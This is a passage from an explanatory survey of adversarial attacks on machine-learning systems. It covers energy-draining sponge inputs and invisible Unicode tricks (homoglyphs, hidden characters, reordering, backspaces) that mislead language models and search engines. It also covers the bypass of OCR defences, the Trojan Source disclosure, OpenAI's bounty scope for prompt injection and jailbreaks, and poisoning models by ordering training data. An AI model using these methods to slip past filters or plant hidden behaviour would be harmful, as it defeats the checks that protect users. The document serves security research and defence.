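For images, the elaborate search proved largely unnecessary. Müller, at Ruhr University Bochum, and Quiring, at Bochum and a research institute in Berkeley, noticed that the sponge images they generated had large areas of flat colour. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), they tried images in which every pixel had almost the same randomly chosen value, and these worked about as well as the images found by search.

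The explanation lies in the network's early layers, which detect small patterns such as edges. A flat picture has none, so the results are all close to zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts the results by amounts fixed in training. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero. In the networks studied, the shift moved values near zero slightly upwards more often than downwards. If it adds 0.1, results between −0.05 and 0.05 all become positive, and none is replaced with zero. A detailed picture might give results between −2 and 2, and the same shift would still leave nearly half of them negative.

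On ResNet-18, 59% of the activations examined were non-zero for ordinary pictures, 67% for both types of Cambridge sponge image, and 71% for flat pictures. Flat pictures were the most effective on three of the seven networks and came fairly close on the others. The Cambridge methods took 23 to 136 minutes of computing per picture, while a flat picture took almost no time. Ordinary photographs with large plain areas, such as the sky, can have a similar effect without any attacker.

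More non-zero activations do not always noticeably increase energy use. For the 2025 survey, the researchers reran several of these attacks on two networks, each trained on two collections of small pictures. The table shows the change in average estimated energy use compared with ordinary pictures on an untampered network.

| Attack | Change in energy use |
|---|---|
| Sponge images from the genetic search | −0.4% to +1.7% |
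| Sponge images from the gradient method | −5.3% to +0.1% |
| Flat pictures | −1.3% to +3.1% |
| Sponge poisoning | +0.6% to +2.4% |

The gradient method sometimes produced images that took less computation to process than ordinary ones, probably because its result depends heavily on the starting image. Sponge poisoning had a far smaller effect than Cinà and colleagues' description suggests, although different settings might make it stronger. Sponge attacks therefore look like a minor problem for ordinary image classifiers.

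### Systems that decide how much work to do

Attackers have more to gain from systems in which the amount of work varies, and the survey lists many attacks on them. Some networks save time by stopping early when they are confident about an easy picture, and DeepSloth (2021) alters pictures so that the network keeps going. Object detectors first propose many overlapping boxes and then discard the duplicates, and Phantom Sponge (2023) floods that last step with boxes. "Verbose images" (2024) makes a model that describes pictures write much longer descriptions. Such a model suits an attacker because its output can become very long, like a translator's, and its input is a picture, which can be adjusted by tiny amounts.

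An input can also make a spiking neural network use more energy. The units in these networks send brief pulses and otherwise stay silent, so on suitable chips the energy use depends almost directly on the number of pulses. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) of Sorbonne University tested three such networks. Using full knowledge of each network, they tailored a change to each input and increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. At least 98% of the answers stayed the same, so a user would notice only that the battery ran down faster.

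Calculating a new change for every input may take too long on a device in use, so the researchers also made one fixed pattern, in about a minute, and applied it to every input. This increased the work by only 9 to 24%, but the attack is easier to carry out. They suggest that a fixed light could have this effect on a camera that records changes in brightness, if placed in its field of view. They estimated the energy from the number of operations and published figures for an Intel chip, rather than measuring it on a device.

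Reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be more vulnerable to such inputs than the translation systems of 2020. Every extra step takes time and energy, and an attacker may be able to prolong the work with a puzzling but readable question, without using strange characters. A strict cut-off is also less suitable for these models, because customers use them for problems that need a long answer.

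The evidence for the attacks described here comes from researchers' own experiments, including the one on Azure, not from known crimes. Real cases could be hard to recognise, since a slow reply or an empty battery usually has an innocent cause. When Shumailov and colleagues write that sponge examples resemble denial-of-service attacks "observed in the wild", they mean ordinary attacks that flood a server.

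## How can text that looks unchanged mislead a language system?

The strings that slowed machine translators down in 2020 were full of backslashes and broken words, so anyone who saw them would have known something was wrong. In *Bad Characters*, released the following year, Boucher, Shumailov and Anderson at Cambridge and Papernot in Toronto looked for changes to a text's encoding that a reader cannot see, which they called imperceptible perturbations. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) notes that he did most of the work on the paper and designed the search method jointly with Shumailov.

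### How a computer stores and displays text

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The version Boucher describes had 143,859 characters from 154 scripts. An encoding turns each code point into bytes. UTF-8, the most common encoding, uses one to four bytes per character. The Latin letter "a" has the code point 97 and takes one byte, while the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it has the code point 1072 and takes two.

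To display text, software converts the bytes to code points, carries out any control characters, and then draws a shape from a font for each remaining character. A control character is an instruction, such as to start a new line or switch to right-to-left writing.

A person sees only the rendered text, while a language model usually receives tokens made directly from the code points, before any control characters take effect. Many different strings can look the same when rendered, so the model may receive something quite different from what the person sees. Boucher's thesis contains a string that looks like "123" but is 100 characters long, because 97 invisible characters follow the digits.

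### Four kinds of invisible change

An invisible character, such as the zero-width space that marks where a line may break, takes up no space on screen. Inside a word, it can make the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, break the word into unusual fragments. Between words, it can add an "unknown" token, the placeholder that many models of the time used for anything outside their fixed dictionary.

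A homoglyph is a character that looks the same, or nearly the same, as another. When Boucher entered "paypal" into Google Translate with a Cyrillic homoglyph in place of the Latin "a", the Russian translation was "папа", which means "father". With the ordinary spelling, it was "PayPal".

Reordering uses the control characters that Unicode provides for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic. In one of Boucher's examples, the stored sentence is "Send money to account", followed by a right-to-left override and the digits 4321. The override reverses the digits on screen, so the reader sees 1234, but the machine translation into French ends in 4321. A thief who owned account 4321 could profit if someone approved the English sentence and a clerk acted on the French one. An attacker can nest control characters to store a string of n characters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different orders that all look alike, or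 eight for a four-digit account number. Boucher and Anderson used the same technique on program code in *Trojan Source*.

Deletion means storing an extra letter followed by a backspace. Software that applies the backspace hides the letter, but the model still receives both characters. This is the least practical of the four techniques because most web browsers show some trace of the extra characters, and copying the displayed text usually omits them. The attacker therefore has to send the stored text directly to the model.

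Criminals had used similar tricks for years. In July 2000 a fake site collected PayPal passwords at an address that ended in a capital "I" instead of a small "l". In 2018 a security firm found phishing messages that got past Microsoft's checks because their links contained zero-width characters. Pajola and Conti recount that case in *Fall of Giants* (2021). They released the paper two months before *Bad Characters* and believed they were the first to use such characters against machine learning. Boucher's claim to the first imperceptible attacks on modern language systems therefore needs some qualification. He and his colleagues added three more kinds of change and an automatic search for the most harmful ones.

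### Searching for the most harmful change

The search needs only black-box access to the model. It uses differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm behind sponge examples:

1. Make 32 candidates at random. Each is a list of numbers that specifies which characters to insert or replace, and where.
2. For each candidate, pick three others, a, b and c. Build a rival by replacing some of the candidate's numbers with a + F × (b − c), where F is a weight between 0 and 2.
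3. Apply the candidate and its rival to the sentence, submit both versions to the model, and keep whichever does more damage.
4. Repeat for up to 10 rounds and return the best candidate.

If the three candidates give positions 12, 9 and 5 and F is 0.5, the rival's position is 12 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 14. The steps get smaller as the candidates become more alike. One search needs about 350 queries if the attacker stores earlier results.

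For translation, the team measured damage by counting the single-letter edits needed to turn the new output back into the original. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer looks for the output closest to it, and one who wants to slow the model down measures its running time.

The experiments also gave the attacker a budget of zero to five changes. In a picture, larger changes are easier to notice, but a sentence with 50 invisible characters looks the same as a sentence with one. The limit therefore made the attack harder than it would be in practice. The attacker may not need the search against simple classifiers. Boucher found that his first or second random attempt usually worked when he made examples by hand.

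### How badly the models did

The team tested five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, finding names, and recognising emotions. They attacked five open-source models from Facebook, IBM and HuggingFace, a company that distributes AI models. They also attacked three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator, and Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. They used 100 to 500 sentences per test on the open-source models, but only 50 for Perspective and 20 for the commercial translators.

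Boucher and colleagues report that a single change made vulnerable models perform significantly worse, and that three changes were enough to break most of them. In the best-known example, a classifier's toxicity score for the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after the team inserted five letters, each followed by a backspace. Across 250 toxic comments, the attacks reduced the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75%.

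Forcing a particular wrong answer also worked fairly well. With five changes, the attacker got the chosen verdict on a pair of sentences in up to 80.0% of cases. About 33% would be expected without an attack, because the team tried each of the three possible verdicts. Hiding the model's confidence made almost no difference (79.6%). The success rate was up to 79.2% for emotions and 90.2% for names, though the names test was lenient, counting a success if any word in the sentence received the chosen label.

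Every system was vulnerable to three of the four kinds of change. The fourth, invisible characters, had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models that identify names and emotions, possibly because the tokenizers discarded them or the training data included them. Examples made for Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

The changes also made the open-source translator take at least twice as long. Reordering slowed it most, probably in part because each reordering adds ten characters, whereas inserting an invisible character adds only one. These slowdowns were smaller than those from the best sponge examples, but a reader would not notice anything odd in the text.

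Other researchers soon used the method on systems that check claims against evidence. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) reports that the search often altered names and main verbs. These changes misled the model that judged the evidence and made the relevant evidence harder to retrieve.

### Hiding and planting search results

A search engine matches the words in a query with the words on a page, so it has the same weakness. During the original research, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. The same words with 250 invisible joiners returned none.

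*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) describes how a propagandist could use invisible changes to text to manipulate search results. Boucher and Anderson were at Cambridge, Shumailov had moved to Oxford, and Pajola and Conti were at Padua. Someone promoting a useless drug might build several websites that praise it, make the same invisible change to the drug's name on each one, and then post the altered name on social media. A reader who copies that name into a search engine finds only those websites, because no other page contains the exact string. The trick depends on readers copying the name, because typing it gives normal results.

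To test this, the team copied 100 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, making one ordinary and seven altered versions of each. They spent a year trying to get Google to index every page, but some never appeared. They could use all 224,219 articles with Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, because it runs on the user's own computer.

The table shows two measures for each search engine. "Hidden" is the share of pages missing from the first page of results when someone searched for the ordinary title. "Found" is the share of searches for an altered title that returned the page with the same alteration.

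| Change | Google: hidden | Google: found | Bing: hidden | Bing: found | Elasticsearch: hidden | Elasticsearch: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 99% |
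| Reordering | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Letter and backspace | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| Letter and delete | 96% | 18% | 71% | 57% | 100% | 99% |

By then Google ignored the two joiners, including the one that had made the earlier search return no results. But homoglyphs and reordering could still both hide a page and bring it up for the right query. Google found only 39% of the unaltered pages in the second test, probably because it treated them as duplicates of the versions with joiners and showed just one. Bing seemed to have no defence against any of the changes.

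The team searched only their own site, so the planted pages did not have to compete with the rest of the web, though few other pages would contain an altered name. A bigger limitation is that they chose the homoglyphs for Google and Bing at random, so a reader might notice some of them. For Elasticsearch, they also tried homoglyphs picked by hand to look right, and these worked just as well.

They also put 100 ordinary questions to Google and Bing across the whole web, with random changes, and measured disruption as

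M = 1 − (results that stay the same ÷ original results)

M is the share of the original results that disappear, so if three of ten remain, M is 0.7. With nine reorderings, M was about 0.99 on Google and 0.98 on Bing. With nine joiners, it was 0.02 on Google but 0.86 on Bing. These figures show that the results changed, but they don't show that an attacker could choose the new ones. Some of the pages that kept appearing were harmless documents whose text had been split into single letters.

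Homoglyphs and reordering also caused the chatbots that Microsoft and Google had recently added to search to cite nearly all different sources. Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed every altered copy of 50 quotations. The team could not test deletion there, because the browser carried out the backspaces first.

### Cleaning the text before the model receives it

On their website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, Boucher and colleagues compare these attacks to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. The general remedy for both is to clean the input before using it. How to clean it depends on the kind of change and the languages the system has to handle.

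Removing invisible characters is the simplest step, but it requires a complete list of them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It found 130 that left no visible trace, but warned that some of these may show up in other programs. Some invisible characters also have a purpose. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) explains that the two joiners are not safe to add freely to Arabic or to scripts that merge letters into combined shapes, where they can change how the text looks. Removing them could damage legitimate text for the same reason.

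If a filter deletes the override in the bank example only from the model's input, the model still receives 4321 while the reader sees 1234. Boucher suggests either putting the characters in the order shown on screen or deleting the override before the user sees the text, in which case the user also sees 4321. A filter against deletion attacks must remove the extra letter as well as the backspace. This is easier because ordinary text rarely needs a backspace.

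Homoglyphs are the hardest to clean up. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, describes normalization, a standard Unicode process, as a way to combine or split sequences of characters. Normalization can turn an "e" followed by a separate accent into the single character "é". It does not turn a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

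Unicode also publishes a table that maps look-alike characters to a common form. The table is useful for comparing two strings, but a system that applied it to all its input would damage real text in other languages. For example, it would turn the Russian word "сор", which means "litter", into the identical-looking English word "cop".

Boucher proposes checking for words that mix alphabets, since people often mix languages in a sentence but rarely within a word. If the system discarded these words, attackers could delete any word they like, so he suggests raising an alarm or converting the odd letters to the word's main alphabet. The check cannot catch a capital "I" in place of a small "l", since both are Latin, or a word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes.

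### Reading the text back from a picture

A more general defence gives the model only what a person would see. The system draws the text as a picture, turns the picture back into characters with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the result to the model. Boucher and colleagues tested this on the altered sentences they had made for the open-source translator, 500 of each kind. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. But OCR makes mistakes, and the translation score on ordinary text fell by 6.2%. It also adds computation to every request.

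Two years later, Boucher, Jenny Blessing and Anderson at Cambridge, with Shumailov at Oxford and Papernot in Toronto, found a way round this defence (*When Vision Fails*, 2023). Unicode has combining marks, which add an accent to the letter before them. An attacker can use them to put a dot under a "t" or a hook over an "o" in an English sentence. The marks appear in the picture that OCR reads, and they often make it misread the letters. The team used the same kind of search to choose the letters and marks.

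The table shows the effect of a budget of five marks. All scores are out of 100. The translation score measures how closely short runs of letters match a human translation, and the question-answering score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| System | Ordinary text | With added marks |
|---|---|---|
| English to French translator, protected by OCR | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM's toxicity classifier, protected by OCR | 87.6 | 31.8 |
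| German to English translator that works directly from pictures | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question-answering model that works directly from code points | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The changes in this attack are visible, so the team checked whether people could still read the text. They asked 194 people to judge whether short sentences were toxic. On six altered sentences that the protected classifier got wrong, between 94% and 99% of the people were right. A reader would notice the marks, but might take them for a fault in the font. The original defence still works against the first four kinds of change, apart from some homoglyphs, but it doesn't work against every change that leaves the text readable.

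Boucher and colleagues recommend removing combining marks before drawing the picture, and say that this stops the attack completely. Their printed filter covers 112 of the 256 marks they count in Unicode, including all those in their experiments, but an attacker could try the others. If the system normalizes the text before filtering it, many letters merge with their accents into single characters, leaving the filter no separate marks to remove.

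Removing accents also causes problems, because some languages use them to distinguish words. In Vietnamese, "ma" means "ghost" and "má" means "mother". Developers who need to keep accents could instead train the system on altered examples, but it may then learn to accept text that people can no longer read.

### What newer models do with these characters

In 2021 the main worry was that a person would see a clear sentence while the model received nonsense. Many newer tokenizers can break any character into bytes instead of replacing it with an "unknown" token, so the model receives specific input that it may have learned to interpret. The model may now receive more than the person sees, because several current models can read certain invisible characters as ordinary text, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*,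 found that models sometimes follow instructions hidden in these characters.

If a filter that checks a model's input ignores invisible characters but the model does not, the filter approves one text and the model acts on another. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built around language models, argues that checks should begin before the text is turned into tokens. It recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned copy and raising an alarm if they differ in suspicious ways. It also recommends testing that the filter and the model treat unusual characters alike, and making hidden characters visible in generated code. These recommendations do not show how many vendors' filters already work this way.

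Homoglyphs still work against some specialised classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector caught every unaltered sample. After the researchers replaced 5% of the characters, or about 15 in each text, it missed 13% of the samples. With 20% replaced, it missed 41%, and further changes made little difference. Because RoBERTa is old, this result applies more to the small classifiers that often serve as filters than to the newest large models.

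Some researchers now use invisible characters for protection. Teachers can hide a mark in an assignment to help them recognise answers that students copied from a chatbot, and document owners can add marks to check later whether someone trained a model on their text. A filter that removes all invisible characters would remove these marks too.

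## What happened when the group reported its text-encoding attacks to vendors?

The control characters that make a translator misread an account number can also make a programmer misread code. Boucher and Anderson, both at Cambridge, noticed this in June 2021 and named the attack Trojan Source. Before publishing it, they privately told the makers of affected products about the flaw and gave them time to fix it, a process called coordinated disclosure. The makers of several language systems received a private warning about *Bad Characters* the same year. Both warnings concerned much the same trick, but the software industry did far more about it than the makers of language systems did.

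### Code that a person and a compiler read differently

Programmers leave comments in their code to explain it to other people, and the compiler skips them. Most languages allow any character in a comment, including the invisible ones that switch between left-to-right and right-to-left writing. On screen, these characters may make words inside a comment appear outside it, or the reverse, but the compiler processes the words in the order the file stores them.

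Boucher gives the example of a short Python program that records a balance of 100 for Alice and then calls a function to subtract 50. On screen, the function starts with a comment that ends in the word "return". In the stored file, the comment ends just before "return", so the word is an instruction. It makes the program leave the function before reaching the line that subtracts the 50, and Alice still has 100.

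In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson made the attack work in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and SQL. In ten of them, they could also define two different functions whose names look the same by replacing a letter in one name with a similar-looking Cyrillic letter. An attacker could submit such code to an open-source project, where reviewers read contributions before accepting them. If they accepted it, any program that uses the project's code would inherit the flaw.

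The programmer Russ Cox, whose objections Kaspersky summarises, argued that the attack was not new, that many editors reveal it by colouring comments differently from code, and that careful checking makes changes to compilers unnecessary. He was at least partly right about novelty. Criminals had long used the same characters to disguise the names of malicious files, and someone had already described a similar trick in a public report to the makers of the Go language, who did not fix it. His point about colouring is weaker, because Boucher found that the colouring varied with the editor and the attack, and doubted that most programmers would investigate an odd colour.

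There was little sign that anyone had used the attack. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, searched more than a billion changes submitted in 2021 for suspicious control characters. Nearly 99% of the matches were harmless. The rest included code deliberately made hard to read. In two cases, a recipient of the confidential warning was trying out the attack in public. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, who welcomed the lack of evidence of real attacks but warned that publication might prompt some.

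### Ninety-nine days to publication

Between 25 July and 4 August 2021, Boucher and Anderson sent a two-page summary, with suggested fixes, to 13 companies and open-source organisations. They delayed publication until 1 November, 99 days after the first warning.

Five of the 13 vendors used an outside firm, HackerOne or BugCrowd, to receive reports of flaws. These firms pass on the reports that fit rules set by each vendor. They often replied within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless. Their staff were used to well-known types of flaw that are easy to demonstrate, and this one was unfamiliar. The report usually got through when the two researchers asked for one of the vendor's own employees to review it. Some companies that handled their own reports also stalled or ignored the warning. In those cases the researchers turned to people they already knew, which an unknown researcher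 might not have been able to do.

Many companies pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw privately. Nine of the first 13 recipients of the report had a bounty programme, and five paid rewards of $525, $1,337, $1,370, $3,000 and $5,000, a total of $11,232. Two of the five had first refused because the report fell outside their rules. Two organisations that Boucher and Anderson told later also had programmes but paid nothing. The money was modest for the work, since answering questions from the first 13 recipients alone took several weeks full-time.

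On 9 September they asked for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-backed centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers warn many suppliers at once. The centre accepted the case the same day, told more suppliers, and provided a private message board where suppliers could also talk to each other. The published paper counts 19 suppliers before the centre added three more, while Boucher's thesis gives 19 as the total after the centre's additions.

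Companies usually pay no bounty for a flaw reported through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants to be paid does better to report to the paying companies one at a time and tell everyone else later. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper of the paper of the same name, calls this conflict of incentives potentially dangerous. Boucher recommends that bounty programmes reward reports made through shared channels, because even a company that pays for early warnings may depend on other people's unpatched software.

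The vendors took the warning more seriously once it had a CVE number, a public reference number for a security flaw. Several recipients could have issued one, but none did. Boucher thinks firms are reluctant to be associated with a flaw that affects everyone. MITRE, which sponsors the numbering system, issued two numbers on 18 October, the day he asked for them. MITRE does not appear to judge whether a reported flaw is real, so the numbers showed little more than that the request had been completed properly.

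Some open-source projects expect people to report flaws in public, which would have revealed the attack, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, advertised no confidential channel. Boucher and Anderson therefore worked through companies such as Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and employs many contributors to open-source projects. Those employees could write fixes in private. The researchers also wrote to a closed mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems, but waited until two weeks before publication because the list allows at most 14 days of secrecy.

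Publicity put pressure on vendors to finish their fixes. However, reviewers at one conference rejected the researchers' paper, partly because the news coverage had revealed who wrote it, even though the organisers had approved the publication date. Another conference later accepted the paper.

### Who repaired their software

Nine of the 19 suppliers had committed to a fix by the time the attack became public. Anderson told Krebs on Security that others were dragging their feet. The following year, Light Blue Touchpaper reported that most of the affected teams had acted, though some did so only after being prodded. The table shows Boucher's findings.

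| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Displays a warning and marks the affected line |
| Bitbucket (code-sharing site) | Displays the control characters as codes |
| GitLab (code-sharing site) | Marks control characters and suspicious look-alike letters |
| Visual Studio Code (editor) | Marks control characters and suspicious look-alike letters |
| Rust compiler | Warns about control characters; already warned about look-alike letters |
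| GCC | Added a warning later, switched on by default |
| Clang (another C compiler) | Added checks to a separate tool, which programmers have to run themselves |
| Julia (scientific language) | Bans control characters that nothing later in the text cancels |
| Python | Said it might act in a future version |
| Go and C# | Made no commitment |
| Java | Closed the report as "Not a Bug" |
| Node.js (runs JavaScript) | Told users to scan their code with other tools |

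Julia's developers did not receive the private warning but acted after reading about the attack, which is an argument for publishing such flaws as well as reporting them privately.

Either the language or the editor can stop the attack, so language maintainers and editor developers each had an excuse to leave the work to the other. Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that its team does not make tools for reviewing code. CERT/CC's public notice, *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters* (Yarbrough, 2021), reproduces the more detailed reasons Node.js gave. The JavaScript standard requires support for these characters. A JavaScript program may also load a file while it is running, when a warning could go unnoticed and a refusal could stop a working service. Checking the files before release avoids both problems and the need to repeat the check every time the program runs.

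CERT/CC's notice does not reliably show which vendors acted. Even after its revision in December 2024, it lists 11 of 16 vendors as "unknown". The 11 include Microsoft and GitLab, which had both released fixes.

### Why the makers of language systems did less

Before *Bad Characters* was published, the researchers warned four suppliers of large language-processing systems about the attacks. They wrote to contacts at the companies because they did not expect the bug bounty programmes to accept flaws in machine learning. As defences, they suggested filtering the text, or rendering it as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition.

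By the time of a talk the following year, only Google had acted, although Microsoft was reportedly working on a fix, according to Light Blue Touchpaper. In his thesis, more than two years after the warnings, Boucher still names Google as the only vendor to have acted. Google's translator now resisted look-alike letters and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to reordering.

Boucher lists the time and money needed to retrain a large model as one possible reason for caution, but this explains little here because neither of the suggested defences requires retraining. A company that runs a translator on its own servers can also add a filter without asking anyone to install it. A better reason for caution is that a careless filter can damage legitimate text.

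The difference in professional culture probably matters more. People who write operating systems expect to release urgent fixes, and Boucher thinks data scientists have no such habit. Data scientists also work with systems that make mistakes on ordinary text every day, so they may see a wrong translation as a quality problem instead of a security flaw. Strictly speaking, Trojan Source was no more clearly a security flaw, because the compilers were following the rules of their languages. But compiler makers already had a process for receiving a report, numbering it and releasing a fix.

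Boucher also describes uncertainty over who should do the work, since a company's security team and its machine learning team may each expect the other to act. Trojan Source caused a similar dispute between the maintainers of programming languages and those of code editors, but there a fix by one side could protect users when the other did nothing. A Java programmer who reviews code on GitHub gets a warning even though Oracle changed nothing. Someone who relies on a company's translator has to either clean the text first or wait for the company to fix the translator.

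*Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the two disclosures as a natural experiment, but they differed in more than the type of product. Suppliers of programming tools also faced CVE numbers, a shared message board and much more press coverage. The comparison is also between only four suppliers and 19. The makers of language systems clearly did less, but the evidence doesn't show how much they would have done under the same pressure.

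### What OpenAI accepts in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI had a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older security programme. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme accepts issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The two programmes' teams sort reports together and can transfer a report between programmes depending on its scope and who is responsible for the problem. This addresses the uncertainty that Boucher described, at least at OpenAI.

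The programme covers prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model treats as instructions from its user, and attacks that make a model leak data. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, products that carry out tasks for a user, and the exposure of the company's secrets.

For anything else, OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay. The report must show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours flaws that OpenAI can fix separately, such as a missing filter. A weakness spread across a model's parameters might not meet it, even if it caused more harm, because the only remedy might be more training, with an uncertain result.

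The policy excludes general ways round the company's content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. For example, it excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. For more serious jailbreaks, the company runs separate campaigns that researchers have to apply to join. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with relevant experience to look for a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biological questions without triggering moderation. That is more than twice the total of all the Trojan Source bounties, but the offer covered one model in one product and lasted two months.

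Under these rules, some of the attacks in *Bad Characters* would be more likely to be accepted than in 2021. The listed categories cover invisible text that takes over an agent and makes it send out private data, but not five hidden letters that get an insult past a toxicity filter. For the second attack, the researcher would have to persuade OpenAI that the harm is direct, though the fix, a filter, would be easy to describe. Other companies may have different rules, and paying for a report does not commit a company to fixing the flaw.

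## Can a model be corrupted without altering its training examples?

Filtering the text that reaches a model cannot remove behaviour that the model learned in training. Attackers usually plant such behaviour by data poisoning, which ordinarily means altering the training examples or their labels. For example, an employee of the firm that supplies photographs for a road-sign classifier could plant the yellow-square backdoor by adding the square to some stop signs and labelling them "speed limit 50", so that the network learns to associate the square with that label. BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues, works this way.

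*LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, notes that backdoors are harder to detect when the attacker leaves the labels correct. It also points out that some companies train chatbots partly on examples submitted by users, so an attacker may not need a job at the supplier. In all these cases, though, the harmful examples are in the data, where a careful inspector might find them. (Training data can also do damage that nobody intends, as when models learn from other models' output.)

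From 2021, members of the Cambridge group and their co-authors looked for ways to corrupt a model without altering its training examples. They attacked the order of the examples, the random numbers, the compiler and the design of the network, all of which developers tend to take for granted.

### Why the order of the examples matters

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relies on training software picking each small batch of examples at random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if an attacker chooses the order instead. Shumailov, Shumaylov, Dmitry Kazhdan, Zhao and Anderson worked at Cambridge, and Papernot and Murat Erdogdu at Toronto and the Vector Institute. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

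Order matters because each step starts where the previous one ended. Suppose a model has a single parameter x, starting at 0, and a step size η of 0.5. One example has the loss (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1 and has the slope x − 1. The other has the loss (x + 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = −1 and has the slope x + 1.

- If the first example comes first, its slope at 0 is −1, so x moves to 0.5. The slope of the second example there is 1.5, so x moves back by 0.75 and ends at −0.25.
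- If the second example comes first, x moves to −0.5 and then ends at +0.25.

The same two examples pull the model in opposite directions, each time towards the one that came last. For a longer series of batches, the result is approximately

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k

g_j is the gradient of batch j at the starting point, and H_j is its Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope changes as each parameter changes. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it depends on the order. In the example, the two gradients cancel and both Hessians are 1. When the first example comes first, the second term is 0.5² × 1 × (−1) = −0.25, which is the whole movement.

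When the step size η is small, η² is very small. A random order pushes the model in different directions on different passes, but an attacker who chooses the order can push it in the same direction every time.

In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson gave the example of a lender that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model. The lender collects data that fairly represent the whole population, but starts the training with ten rich men and ten poor women. The first examples have the most influence in this story. This can happen in a real network because it has many possible solutions, and the early training steps may determine which one the later steps refine. The paper did not test this case and left fairness to future work.

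### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

The attacker in the paper controls part of the system that delivers examples to the model, such as the disk, the operating system or the code that fetches data in advance. They need no prior knowledge of the model or the data. During the first epoch (one full pass through the training examples), they let everything through, record it, and train a small model of their own on the same batches. Calculating Hessians for a large network would take too long, so from the second epoch they rank the examples by their loss on the small model. They might then deliver the examples from lowest loss to highest, or alternate between the two ends of the list.

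Reordering changes the order of whole batches. Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches but still uses each one once per epoch. Replacing lets the attacker repeat some examples and leave out others.

The table shows the best accuracy that the networks reached on test examples. The ranges cover four ways of ordering the data.

| Task | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
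|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 categories | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| News articles, sorted by topic | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Even these figures overstate how well the networks did under reshuffling. The best result came in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only watching. In nearly all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Reshuffling does more harm than reordering batches because random batches are much alike. The average of 32 random examples varies only about a sixth as much as single examples, whereas sorting the examples individually produces some batches full of easy cases and others full of hard ones.

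Much of the damage that the table attributes to reordering may come from repetition. Software that trains image classifiers often crops and rotates each picture differently in every epoch, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the pictures. In this test, the attacker kept reusing the batches recorded in the first epoch, with the same crops. When the team drew fresh batches and crops each time, reordering batches of 32 lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point with 10 categories and 3 with 100. Reordering also hardly affected the news classifier, which used no crops. Reshuffling was still very harmful with fresh batches, and accuracy with 10 categories never rose above about 35%.

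The weakness affects small models too. When the team fitted a straight line to points fed in by order of their error, the line's two parameters kept swinging around the correct values without settling.

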